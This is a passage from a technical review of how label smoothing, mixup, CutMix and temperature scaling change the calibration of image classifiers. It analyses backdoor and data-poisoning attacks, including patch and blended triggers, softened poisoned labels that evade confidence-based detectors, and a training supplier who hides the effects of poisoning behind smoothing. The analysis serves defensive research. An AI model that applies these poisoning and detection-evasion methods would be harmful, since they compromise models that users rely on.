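The attacks on confidence described so far require access to a client's training software or to a model's weights. A well-meaning developer can change a model's confidence just as much with label smoothing, a common training option that makes every training label slightly less certain. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, trace the method to a 2016 paper on image classification and note that many leading image classifiers have used it since. Attackers can also use it, by smoothing only the labels of the triggered examples.

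### The smoothed target

An ordinary label gives probability 1 to one class and 0 to the others. Label smoothing with factor $a$ mixes in an equal share for every class, so that class $k$ receives

$$(1-a)\,y_k + \frac{a}{K},$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. The labelled class therefore gets $1 - a + a/K$. At $a = 0.1$ with ten classes, it gets 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. (Mixup also produces softened labels, but by blending pairs of examples.)

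*Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023) analyses how this affects training. If $p$ is the model's probability for the labelled class, the upward push on that class's logit changes from $1 - p$ to $0.91 - p$. The push is 0 at $p = 0.91$ and turns downward above that, whereas with an ordinary label it never quite reaches 0.

Suppose a network fits these targets and is equally confident on clean test images, with a mean confidence of 91%. If it classifies 97% of those images correctly, its signed ECE is $97 - 91 = +6$ points, so it is underconfident even without an attack. At 85% accuracy, it would be overconfident by 6 points. A fixed smoothing factor therefore suits a model whose error rate is roughly $a$ and makes a more accurate one underconfident. In *FedLAS*, Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026) argue that uniform smoothing addresses only overconfidence,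 and propose a version that checks for signs of both overconfidence and underconfidence during training.

Smoothing is closely related to random label flipping. If an attacker flips 9% of the labels at random in a ten-class task, the average label on pictures of cats is 0.91 for "cat" and 0.01 for each other class, the same as the smoothed target. The training loss is linear in the labels, so a network that cannot tell the mislabelled cats from the others gets the same average gradient in both cases. This averaging may be part of why Khan and Misri's model became 4.6 points underconfident when about a tenth of its training labels were false. Unlike smoothing, flipping gives some images of a class false labels, which a network can memorize.

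The table applies smoothing with $a = 0.1$ to the idealized ten-class models from the flipped-label argument. All the figures are derived.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Signed ECE, no smoothing | Signed ECE, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100% | 0 | +9 |
| 20% flipped, model averages | 100% | +20 | +27 |
| 20% flipped, model memorizes | 80% | −20 | −11 |

Smoothing shifts each model towards underconfidence by 7 to 9 points. This makes the effect of label flips look larger than it is in a model that averages the labels, and masks almost half of the overconfidence in a model that memorizes them.

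### Smoothing an overconfident model

Müller and colleagues showed that smoothing can reduce the ECE as much as adjusting the temperature after training.

| Task | ECE, ordinary labels | ECE, smoothed labels | ECE, ordinary labels and fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 15.0% | 2.4% ($a = 0.05$) | 2.1% ($T = 1.9$) |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 7.1% | 3.5% ($a = 0.1$) | 2.2% ($T = 1.4$) |
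| English–German translation | 5.6% | 1.9% ($a = 0.1$) | 1.8% ($T = 1.13$) |

The two image classifiers had error rates of about 28% and 19%, high enough to allow substantial overconfidence, and their fitted temperatures above 1 confirm that they were overconfident. Lowering their confidence brought it closer to their accuracy. The translation model's ECE also improved, but its NLL got worse.

Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, also found that smoothing improved calibration in ResNets trained for 800 passes through the data. They link overconfidence to training that packs each class's images too tightly in the network's last layer. Smoothing limits the size of the weights and features there, which limits the logits.

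Recalibration can change whether a smoothed model is better calibrated than an unsmoothed one. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), models trained with some smoothing were the best calibrated on corrupted ImageNet images before temperature scaling, but models trained without smoothing were the best calibrated afterward.

### Smoothing an accurate model

Struppek and colleagues come closest to studying smoothing, calibration and backdoors together, though their main subject is privacy. They studied model inversion, in which an attacker uses a trained face recognizer to reconstruct what the people in its training data look like. Smoothing made these reconstructions more faithful. They also measured the recognizers' accuracy and ECE.

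The networks were trained to identify the person in a photograph from among 530 people in the FaceScrub dataset or 1,000 in CelebA. The smoothing factor in the table is 0.1.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy, ordinary labels | Accuracy, smoothed | ECE, ordinary labels | ECE, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 94.93% | 97.39% | 0.062 | 0.194 |
| FaceScrub, ResNeXt-50 | 95.25% | 97.54% | 0.077 | 0.146 |
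| FaceScrub, DenseNet-121 | 95.72% | 97.15% | 0.187 | 0.045 |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 87.05% | 95.11% | 0.090 | 0.455 |
| CelebA, ResNeXt-50 | 87.85% | 95.27% | 0.117 | 0.400 |
| CelebA, DenseNet-121 | 86.05% | 92.88% | 0.096 | 0.411 |

Smoothing improved accuracy in all six comparisons and raised the ECE in five. These ECEs use 10 bins and the $\ell_2$ norm, so they are not comparable with the 15-bin $\ell_1$ figures of Müller and colleagues. If the norm includes the usual square root, as assumed here, each figure is an upper bound on the $\ell_1$ ECE for the same bins.

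These figures are unsigned, but the largest ones are enough to show the direction of miscalibration. In any bin, a model's overconfidence cannot exceed its error rate. The smoothed ResNet-152 on CelebA has an error rate of 4.9%, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.049 of the mean squared gap between its confidence and accuracy, which is $0.455^2 \approx 0.207$. At least three quarters of that squared gap must therefore come from underconfidence.

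The DenseNet-121 on FaceScrub went the other way, and its figures are strange. With smoothing, its accuracy of 97.15% and ECE of 0.045 imply an average confidence of at least 92.6%, although its training target was only 90.0%. Without smoothing, its ECE of 0.187 is so large for an error rate of 4.3% that the model was almost certainly underconfident, which is unusual for a network trained on ordinary labels. Swapping the two ECEs would remove both oddities and bring the network into line with the other five, so the table may contain an error, but this is only a guess. Struppek and colleagues give one ECE per setting, with no spread between seeds, so chance in training may also explain some of the difference.

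For the ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, they also tried stronger smoothing. The fourth column in the next table is calculated as accuracy minus the training target, which would equal the signed ECE if the network's confidence on test images matched that target.

| Smoothing factor | Accuracy | Training target | Accuracy minus target | Measured ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.93% | 100% | −5.1 points | 6.2% |
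| 0.1 | 97.39% | 90.0% | +7.4 points | 19.4% |
| 0.2 | 97.23% | 80.0% | +17.2 points | 24.8% |
| 0.3 | 96.96% | 70.1% | +26.9 points | 32.5% |

An operator who accepts only predictions with confidence above 0.9, as in Lee and colleagues' clinic, would have to review nearly every prediction from the last two models, although both are more accurate than the unsmoothed one.

### Why test confidence falls below the target

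The measured ECE is larger than the calculated value for every smoothed model, probably because the models are less confident on test images than on training images. Müller and colleagues found that smoothing pulls the training images of each class into a tight cluster in the last layer, but in their CIFAR-100 network the test images spread out from the cluster towards the centre. Struppek and colleagues used a toy example with three classes of points on a plane. Their network trained on ordinary labels was confident almost everywhere, while their smoothed network was confident only near the training points.

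With many classes, this spread makes the softmax confidence fall sharply when the logit gap shrinks. To give one of 530 people a probability of 0.90 and share the rest equally, the network needs a gap of about 8.5 between the top logit and each of the others. If a test photograph produces only three quarters of that gap, the answer is still right, but its confidence is 52%. With ten classes, the same proportional loss lowers confidence from 91% to 77%. A network trained on ordinary labels can keep widening the gap. If the gap has reached 15 on 530 classes, losing a quarter of it still leaves 99% confidence.

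If this explanation is right, underconfidence should be worse with fewer training photographs per person, because new photographs are then less likely to land near the training clusters. On FaceScrub, the smoothed ResNet-152 had an ECE of 0.537 with 10 training photographs per person, 0.321 with 50, and 0.194 with the full dataset. But the unsmoothed network's ECE also fell, from 0.211 to 0.068 and then 0.062, so part of the improvement is unrelated to smoothing. Under this explanation, the shortfall should also be slightly larger with stronger smoothing, but the excess in the last table shrinks from 12 points to about 6.

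Struppek and colleagues also tried negative smoothing as a privacy defence. At $a = -0.05$ with ten classes, the labelled class gets a target of 1.045 and each of the others −0.005. No probability can reach 1.045, so training keeps pushing the labelled class's probability up, and they describe the resulting models as overconfident. On FaceScrub, the ResNet-152 trained with negative smoothing had 91.45% accuracy and an ECE of 0.147.

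### Smoothing on poisoned data

In an appendix, Struppek and colleagues tested whether label smoothing affects backdoors. Their face datasets have few photographs per person, and they could not reliably train backdoored models on them with any smoothing factor, so they switched to ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They trained ResNet-152s with 10% of the images poisoned and relabelled as class 0. The BadNets trigger was a small checkerboard in the lower right corner, and the Blended trigger was a faint noise pattern over the whole image.

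| Smoothing factor | Training data | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Unpoisoned | 81.71% | – |
| 0.1 | BadNets | 80.59% | 98.64% |
| 0.1 | Blended | 80.41% | 98.25% |
| 0 | Unpoisoned | 82.37% | – |
| 0 | BadNets | 81.17% | 100.0% |
| 0 | Blended | 80.31% | 95.48% |
| −0.05 | Unpoisoned | 78.17% | – |
| −0.05 | BadNets | 14.62% | 100.0% |
| −0.05 | Blended | 72.76% | 48.05% |

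Ordinary smoothing did not stop either attack. It lowered the success rate of BadNets by 1.4 points and raised that of Blended by 2.8 points. Without repeated runs, both changes could be due to chance. Poisoning reduced clean accuracy by 1 to 2 points with or without smoothing.

Negative smoothing halved the success rate of Blended but left clean accuracy more than 5 points below the unpoisoned model's. The BadNets model with negative smoothing is a failed training run. Its results were close to those of a classifier that predicted class 0 for every image, which would have about 10% clean accuracy and a 100% attack success rate.

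Struppek and colleagues did not report ECE or confidence for any of the nine ImageNette models in their backdoor experiments. They measured calibration only on unpoisoned FaceScrub face recognizers, and that result may not carry over to the ImageNette models. The smoothed face recognizers were more accurate than their 90% target, which made underconfidence likely. The smoothed ImageNette models had an accuracy of about 80% and a target of 91%, so they could be overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated.

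A backdoor as successful as these should lower clean confidence by only about half a percentage point, according to the earlier formula for missed triggers. Label smoothing at 0.1 lowers the training target by 9 points. If the poisoned model were trained with smoothing and the control without it, most of the measured difference in clean confidence would come from the smoothing.

### Why the backdoor survives

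Smoothing also softens the labels of poisoned images, but it does not change which class they favour. A cat image with the trigger and the false label "class 0" has a target of 0.91 for class 0 and 0.01 for "cat". The trigger still predicts class 0 better than anything else in the image, so a network that uses it still outputs class 0, though with about 91% confidence instead of nearly 100%.

Smoothing weakens the network's incentive to learn the trigger but doesn't remove it. Suppose the network already fits the clean images. If it ignores the trigger, it gives a triggered cat image a probability of 0.91 for "cat" and only 0.01 for class 0, and its loss is 4.56. If it uses the trigger, the loss is 0.50, the lowest possible with these labels. Learning the trigger therefore lowers the loss by about 4.1 on each poisoned image, or 0.41 per training image at a 10% poisoning rate. With ordinary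 labels the reduction would be larger and would grow with the network's confidence. It would be about 9.2 if the network gave class 0 a probability of 0.0001.

A weaker incentive to fit the training labels could matter when there are few poisoned images. *Mithridates* (2023) argues that even basic methods against overfitting, including small changes to the labels, make a network more resistant to backdoors because it is less likely to fit small subsets of its training data. Struppek and colleagues' result does not contradict this, because they poisoned a large share of their training images, one tenth. *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (2023) trains a separate model to pick up the trigger and uses smoothing as one of four ways to cope with the attacker's false labels. Its experiments suggest that handling the false labels mainly helps the defended model keep its accuracy on clean data.

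If smoothing did make a network miss more triggers, it could lower clean confidence through the missed examples as well as through the softened labels. At a 10% poisoning rate, missing half of the triggers would add about 5 points to the drop caused by the softened labels.

### An attacker who softens only the poisoned labels

Backdoored models are usually almost certain of the target class when the trigger is present, and many defences rely on that certainty to detect them. *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack* (Peng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) weakens the link between trigger and target class so that the model only slightly prefers the target class. In general terms, it does this by keeping the correct labels on some of the triggered examples. It leaves the labels of untouched examples unchanged, so unlike a developer's label smoothing, it does not lower the training target for clean images.

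Peng and colleagues compared backdoors that use softened labels with ordinary backdoors on four datasets and three kinds of trigger. Clean accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points in the 12 comparisons, and was higher with softened labels in five and lower in seven. With softened labels, confidence on triggered inputs was often far below the near-100% of ordinary backdoors, but they did not measure confidence on clean inputs. Their accuracy table has no unpoisoned model, so it shows only that softened labels affect clean accuracy about as much as ordinary false labels do.

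The earlier derivation gives a rough estimate of the effect on clean confidence. If a share $s$ of the triggered examples carry false labels and the others keep correct ones, the false-label share around clean inputs becomes

$$f = \frac{r\,u\,s}{1 - r + r\,u},$$

with $r$ the poisoning rate and $u$ the share of triggers that the model misses. Peng and colleagues poisoned 4% of the training images. If the model missed a tenth of the triggers, an ordinary backdoor would lower clean confidence by about 0.4 points, and one with half of the false labels by about 0.2. However, a weaker link between trigger and class may also be harder to learn. If softening doubled the share of missed triggers from a tenth to a fifth, the loss would be back at 0.4 points. Even a model that missed every trigger would lose only about 2 points.

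Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *LSP Framework*, soften the labels of triggered examples to defeat defences that try to reconstruct the trigger. They assume an attacker who runs the whole training process for a customer. On Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy was 90.2% for the unpoisoned model and for the BadNets models with ordinary and softened labels. On CIFAR-10, it was 92.4% without poisoning, 92.2% with an ordinary WaNet backdoor and 93.5% with a softened one. The higher accuracy with softened labels may be variation between training runs. Their main results include accuracy, attack success and detection scores, but no calibration measure.

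An attacker who runs the training could also smooth the clean labels, which would change confidence on clean inputs far more than softening the poisoned labels would. The FaceScrub ResNet-152 trained with a smoothing factor of 0.3 was 2 points more accurate than the unsmoothed network and had an ECE five times as high. The supplier could truthfully tell a customer who asked that label smoothing is standard practice.

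## Mixup and CutMix

Mixup and CutMix combine two training images into one and divide the label between the two classes, so the amount of certainty they remove varies, whereas label smoothing removes the same amount from every label. Developers use mixup and CutMix mainly to improve accuracy, but they also change a model's confidence on clean inputs. CutMix can block most of a simple patch-trigger attack that mixup doesn't weaken at all.

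### Two ways to combine images

Mixup takes two random training images $x_i$ and $x_j$ with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, draws a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and trains the network on the blend

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

With a weight of $\lambda = 0.6$, Mixup blends a cat image and a truck image into one image labeled 60% "cat" and 40% "truck". It draws $\lambda$ from a Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$) distribution, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the mixing. A small $\alpha$ gives weights mostly near 0 or 1, so most blends look like one of the two originals. At $\alpha = 1$, all weights between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

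CutMix cuts a rectangle out of one image and pastes it over the same place in another. It splits the label by area, so a cat picture with 30% of its area covered by part of a truck picture is labeled 70% "cat" and 30% "truck". Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026), who call CutMix the standard mixing method in *OA-CutMix*, used a segmentation model to outline the object in each ImageNet photograph. They then compared each image's share of the label with its share of the visible object pixels. The two shares differed by 21.5 percentage points on average. In 17% of the combined images, one class received part of the label although none of its object was visible, usually because the pasted rectangle held only background.

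### Calibration without poisoning

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, studied mixup's effect on calibration when the method was known mainly for improving accuracy. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, mixup with $\alpha = 0.4$ raised accuracy from 95.1% to 96.2% and lowered the ECE from 2.3% to 1.9%. With $\alpha = 1$, accuracy was almost as high, but the ECE rose to 10%. They attribute the rise to underconfidence, which must account for at least 6 of the 10 points, since the model's error rate was 4% and overconfidence can't contribute more than that.

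They also trained networks for 1,000 epochs. The ECE of the mixup models stayed low, probably because the same blend almost never appears twice in training, which leaves the network little to memorize.

*Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2023) varied $\alpha$ more systematically. The table shows its results for a ResNet-34, averaged over four runs. The second column is the average weight of the dominant image in the blend, calculated from the Beta distribution.

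| $\alpha$ | Average larger weight | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixup | – | 94.69% | 3.65% | 73.47% | 13.00% |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 95.37% | 2.02% | 76.01% | 3.06% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 95.71% | 6.85% | 77.14% | 8.06% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 95.97% | 12.30% | 78.11% | 11.92% |

On both datasets, the ECE falls and then rises as the mixing gets stronger, while accuracy keeps improving. This is probably because the model goes from overconfident to well calibrated to underconfident. By the same argument from the error rate, underconfidence must account for at least 8 of the 12.3 points of ECE on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 1$. A developer who picks $\alpha$ for accuracy alone would choose 1 on both datasets and get a badly calibrated model on CIFAR-10.

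Strong mixup causes underconfidence because the network rarely trains on unblended images. A blend that is 90% cat looks almost like a pure cat image, but its label assigns "cat" only 0.9. A network that can't distinguish the two will also be less confident on the pure image.

Thulasidasan and colleagues tested whether the softened labels or the blended images produce the calibration benefit. When they blended images but gave each blend the full label of the class with the larger weight, the benefit disappeared. Bouniot and colleagues' results are less clear-cut, because when they blended inputs at $\alpha = 1$ but kept ordinary labels, ECE still fell from 3.65% to 1.92% on CIFAR-10 and from 13.00% to 9.90% on CIFAR-100.

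The effect also depends on the dataset. *Co-Mixup* (2021) compares ordinary training, mixup and CutMix on three datasets, with 10 bins:

| Dataset | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, mixup | ECE, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4.5% | 6.2% | 12.0% |
| ImageNet | 5.9% | 1.2% | 4.3% |

According to the paper, its mixup classifiers tend to be underconfident. The improvement with mixup on ImageNet is consistent with the results of Bouniot and colleagues, in which a ResNet-50's ECE fell from 4.12% to 1.8%.

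Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021) proved in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* that mixup improves calibration in certain statistical models with high-dimensional data, and that the benefit grows with the model's capacity. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) considers data in which the classes overlap, so that some inputs have no certain answer. On such data, a network that fits every training label gives nearly every input a confidence near 1. Temperature scaling may not correct this, while training with mixup can give good calibration.

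On ordinary image benchmarks, however, temperature scaling can remove mixup's advantage. Bouniot and colleagues' ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 4.30% without mixup and 2.20% with it. After they fitted a temperature to each model, the ECE was 0.58% without mixup and 1.47% with it. The order also reversed on CIFAR-100, much as it did for label smoothing on corrupted ImageNet images.

Mixup's underconfidence adds to underconfidence from other methods. Averaging the probabilities of several networks also lowers confidence, and *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) found that adding mixup worsened calibration with all three ensemble techniques it tested.

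More recent work tries to correct the underconfidence. In *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration*, Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attach a second classifier with adjustable confidence to the network and make that classifier more confident when the network trains with mixup. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) replaces the overlaid images with generated ones that combine features of two classes while keeping the objects whole. Bouniot and colleagues mix similar images more strongly than dissimilar ones, which gave an ECE of 1.81% on CIFAR-10 and 2.72% on CIFAR-100.

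### Why a trigger can survive mixup

In a clean-label attack with "truck" as the target class, an attacker might add a small white patch to the corner of every training image of a truck and leave the labels unchanged. Mixup might then blend one of these images with a picture of a deer.

1. At a weight of 0.6 for the truck, every pixel of the patch keeps its place and contributes 60% of its brightness. The deer's corner supplies the rest.
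2. The label becomes 60% "truck" and 40% "deer".
3. At a weight of 0.3, the patch has 30% of its strength and "truck" has 30% of the label. A blend of two trucks has the patch at full strength and a label of 100% "truck".
4. The strength of the patch therefore equals the "truck" share of the label in every blend, and the network can get that share right without learning what a truck looks like.
5. At test time, the attacker puts the patch on a deer at full strength. On the scale that the network has learned, this means "truck".

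Mixing weakens the trigger and the label by the same factor, so they remain linked. This is also true in a dirty-label attack. For example, if an image of a cat with the trigger and the false label "dog" is mixed in with a weight of 0.6, the mixed example contains 60% of the trigger and 60% of the "dog" label.

### Why CutMix can break the link

CutMix either shows the patch at full strength or hides it, while the label depends only on the area each picture contributes. If a truck picture with the patch in its corner is the background, the pasted rectangle may cover that corner, and if the truck picture supplies the rectangle, the corner may be left out. In both cases the combined image is labeled partly "truck" but has no patch.

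A rough calculation shows how much CutMix weakens the link between the patch and the "truck" label. If the patch is tiny, every split of the area is equally likely, and the chance of seeing the patch equals the truck picture's share of the area, then the patch is visible in half of the images that combine a truck with another class. On average, "truck" gets two thirds of the label when the patch is visible and still gets one third when it is hidden. The patch therefore predicts the label unreliably, and the network does better if it learns to estimate how much of the truck is visible.

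With false labels, CutMix can remove the trigger and leave a mislabeled clean piece, such as an ordinary piece of cat still partly labeled "dog". Under the same assumptions, one third of the weight of the false labels falls on such pieces. Using this third as $u$, the share of missed triggers, in the earlier formula gives a false-label share of about 3.6% around clean inputs at a poisoning rate of 10%. A network trained with CutMix on poisoned data might therefore be up to 3.6 points less confident on clean inputs than one trained with CutMix on clean data. No experiment has confirmed this derived estimate.

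The trigger also remains useful to the network in that attack, because nothing else in a cat picture predicts the label "dog". CutMix should therefore be a weaker defence against false labels than against the patched trucks.

### The experiments of 2020 and 2021

In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020), Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues tested mixup and CutMix on almost exactly this attack. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 after adding a 4 × 4 pixel patch to images of one randomly chosen target class. They then put the patch on test images of another class and counted how often the network predicted the target class. They patched either every training image of the target class (10% of the training set) or a tenth of them (1% of the training set).

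*DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with 20 runs per setting instead of four, each with a different pair of classes.

| Training | Clean accuracy, 10% of class patched | Attack success, 10% patched | Clean accuracy, whole class patched | Attack success, whole class patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 94.3% | 45.6% | 85.0% | 98.3% |
| Mixup | 94.4% | 23.9% | 85.3% | 99.8% |
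| CutMix | 95.1% | 7.0% | 94.2% | 14.1% |

When the whole class was patched, mixup did not weaken the attack, as expected from the argument above, while CutMix blocked most of it. When a tenth of the class was patched, mixup halved the attack's success rate. Most target-class images had no patch in that case, so the network had to learn their real features and relied less on the trigger.

The 2020 figures have the same order but differ in size. When the whole class was patched, attack success was 100% without a defence, 100% with mixup and 36% with CutMix. When a tenth was patched, it was 57%, 42% and 23%. Averages over four runs are less reliable, which may explain the difference in size.

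In the last two columns, clean accuracy without CutMix fell to 85%, about 9 points lower than with a tenth of the class patched. The target class makes up a tenth of the test images, so the network would lose about that much accuracy if it failed on nearly all clean images of that class. It had apparently learned the patch instead of the class. With mixup, the loss was the same. CutMix recovered almost all of the lost accuracy because the network had to learn from truck pictures in which the patch was hidden. Borgnia and colleagues give the same explanation.

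Mixing was less dependable against other attacks. Witches' Brew makes faint changes to training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen test image. In the 2020 experiments, it succeeded in 90% of runs without a defence, 45% with mixup and 75% with CutMix. Blending four images at once cut the success rate to 5% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.1% to 87.5%. When the attacker prepared the poison on a network that used the same augmentation, the attack succeeded in 72% of runs with mixup, 60% with CutMix and 55% with four-image blends. Mixing is common in training, so attackers can anticipate it, which limits the protection it offers.

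### Later tests

Some later work has found CutMix useful against backdoors, at least with patch triggers. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) reports low attack success at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1% with a CutMix variant in self-supervised training, where the network learns from unlabeled images.

Others found the protection incomplete. *Mitigating Backdoor Attack Via Prerequisite Transformation* (2023), a single-author preprint that gives few details, tested both methods against attacks that use false labels. Clean accuracy and attack success were both high in the second half of training, which fits the argument that the trigger stays useful when the labels are false.

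Triggers that cover the whole image, such as WaNet's warping, are also a problem for CutMix. Any rectangle cut from a warped image carries some of the warping, and its share of the label grows with its area, so CutMix preserves the link between trigger and label much as mixup does.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, tested mixup and CutMix inside a larger defence that first filters out suspicious images and later relabels them. Attack success with BadNets was below 1% for both methods, but with WaNet it was still 42.1% for mixup and 53.2% for CutMix. The paper's table has identical figures for WaNet and another attack, Dynamic, so one of the two columns may be a copying error. Zhu and colleagues then replaced CutMix with their own method, which finds the region that most affects the network and blends it with the same region of another image. With this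 change, the complete defence reduced attack success with WaNet to 0.5%.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, use mixup to dilute triggers. They study semi-supervised learning with a small, trustworthy labelled set and unlabelled images that the attacker has poisoned. Their version of mixup blends each unlabelled image with a labelled one and always gives the labelled image the larger weight, so a trigger appears mostly with the labels of other classes.

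This mixing alone cut the success rate of an attack with a mosaic pattern from 93.8% to 26.7% on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. On CIFAR-100 it cut the rate from 91.8% to 53.8%. Wang, Geng and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the number of classes, and arithmetic supports this. Suppose the labelled image has 75% of the weight on average and its class is random. With ten classes, the trigger appears with the target class for about 32% of the label weight and with each other class for 7.5%. With 100 classes, the shares are about 26% and 0.75%, so the target class stands out far more. To reduce the success rate to 2.5% on CIFAR-10 and 3.2% on CIFAR-100, they also had to blur the images and change the loss. The full defence reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 5.7 points.

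### Comparing like with like

The choice of $\alpha$ can change clean calibration much more than a typical backdoor should. In Bouniot and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, mixup at $\alpha = 1$ added almost 9 points to the ECE without any poison, while a well-learned backdoor is expected to change it by only about half a point. The control therefore needs the same $\alpha$ as the poisoned run and, if the recipe alternates between mixup and CutMix, the same proportion of each.

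A model trained with mixup can be well calibrated and still contain a backdoor. Suppose that a mixup model trained on clean data has 94.4% accuracy and an average confidence of 85%, which is plausible for $\alpha = 1$. Its signed ECE is +9.4 points. In an extreme attack, the attacker patches the whole target class. If accuracy drops to 85.3%, as in the 2021 experiment, and average confidence stays at 85%, the signed ECE falls to +0.3 points. The backdoored model is then almost perfectly calibrated on average, but the trigger still works 99.8% of the time. Detecting the 9-point shift in calibration would require a mixup-trained control, though the accuracy would also reveal this attack.

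A less conspicuous attack might not show up in either figure. When a tenth of the class was patched and mixup was used, clean accuracy was 94.4%, and the trigger still worked on about one image in four. All the labels were correct, so the earlier derivation predicts no change in clean confidence from false labels.

None of the mixing studies described here reports both calibration and attack success for the same models, although such a study may exist. Thulasidasan and colleagues measured ECE on models trained on clean data, while Borgnia and colleagues measured clean accuracy and attack success on poisoned models. Both groups used ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, so anyone repeating Borgnia and colleagues' 2021 experiment could get the missing figures by saving the logits on the clean test images and training a matching control for each augmentation.

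## Recalibrating a poisoned model

Developers often adjust a trained model's confidence before deployment, and an operator who receives a model from someone else may do the same. If the model is poisoned, the adjustment can repair its confidence on clean inputs, leave it unchanged or make it much worse, depending largely on which examples the operator uses and who labelled them.

### Fitting one temperature

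Temperature scaling divides all of a trained model's logits by the same fitted number. Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the method for calibration.

1. Set aside labelled examples that the network did not train on, the calibration set. For CIFAR-100, they kept 5,000 images for this, alongside 45,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
2. Run the trained network on the calibration set and store the logits. The network's weights stay fixed from here on.
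3. Find the positive temperature $T$ that minimizes the negative log-likelihood

$$\text{NLL}(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{e^{z_{i y_i}/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_{ik}/T}},$$

where $z_{ik}$ is the logit of class $k$ on example $i$ and $y_i$ is that example's label.

4. Divide the logits of every later input by this $T$.

The search for $T$ takes a fraction of a second because the NLL is convex in $1/T$, so any local minimum is also the global one. Wang, Feng and Zhang, in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), tried every value from 0.01 to 10 in steps of 0.01.

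With two classes, it is easy to see what the best temperature balances. Let the margin $m_i$ be the gap between the predicted class's logit and the other one, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the prediction matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Setting the derivative of the NLL to zero gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,\bigl(a_i - \sigma(m_i/T)\bigr) = 0,$$

where $\sigma(m_i/T)$ is the model's confidence at temperature $T$. This says that confidence equals accuracy on average, with each example weighted by its margin. The signed ECE after fitting is therefore usually close to 0 but not exactly 0, and the examples with the largest margins have the most influence on $T$.

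Temperature scaling cannot remove or weaken a backdoor. Dividing the logits by any positive $T$ changes no predicted class, just as doubling them changed none in the earlier sign-classifier example, so clean accuracy and attack success rate stay the same.

Temperature scaling can change which inputs the model is least sure about. This can happen only with three or more classes, because with two classes a larger margin means higher confidence at any temperature. Suppose one photograph has the logits 8, 7 and 0, and another has 2, 0 and 0. At $T = 1$ their confidences are 0.73 and 0.79, but at $T = 2$ they are 0.62 and 0.58, so the model is now less sure about the second photograph. A clinic that reviews its 500 least confident readings each day might therefore review different readings after recalibration.

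### Methods that can change predictions

Other methods fit more than one number. For two-class problems, Platt scaling replaces the probability $\sigma(z)$ with $\sigma(az + b)$ and fits both $a$ and $b$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that temperature scaling is the special case in which $b = 0$. The shift $b$ moves the value of $z$ at which the prediction switches. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1$, an input with $z = 1.5$ goes from a probability of 82% to 44%, so the model predicts the other class.

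Vector scaling extends Platt scaling to many classes by giving each class its own scale and shift, and matrix scaling lets each class's new logit depend on all the old ones. Histogram binning sorts the calibration examples into bins by predicted probability and replaces each probability with the share of examples in its bin that belong to the class. Isotonic regression also uses bins, but it fits their boundaries to the data and requires that the new probabilities never decrease as the old ones increase. For many classes, Guo and colleagues applied histogram binning and isotonic regression to each class separately, rescaled the results to sum to 1 and predicted the class with the largest value.

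The table gives their ECEs for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100.

| Method | Numbers fitted for 100 classes | Can predictions change? | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.53% |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | No | 1.26% |
| Vector scaling | 200 | Yes | 1.32% |
| Matrix scaling | 10,100 | Yes | 25.49% |
| Histogram binning, per class | Several per class | Yes | 2.66% |
| Isotonic regression, per class | Several per class | Yes | 4.99% |

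Matrix scaling made calibration worse because it fitted 10,100 parameters to 5,000 images. Guo and colleagues also note that the binning methods tend to change predictions and lower accuracy. Histogram binning leaves predictions unchanged if an operator applies it only to the confidence of the predicted class, as Wang, Feng and Zhang did.

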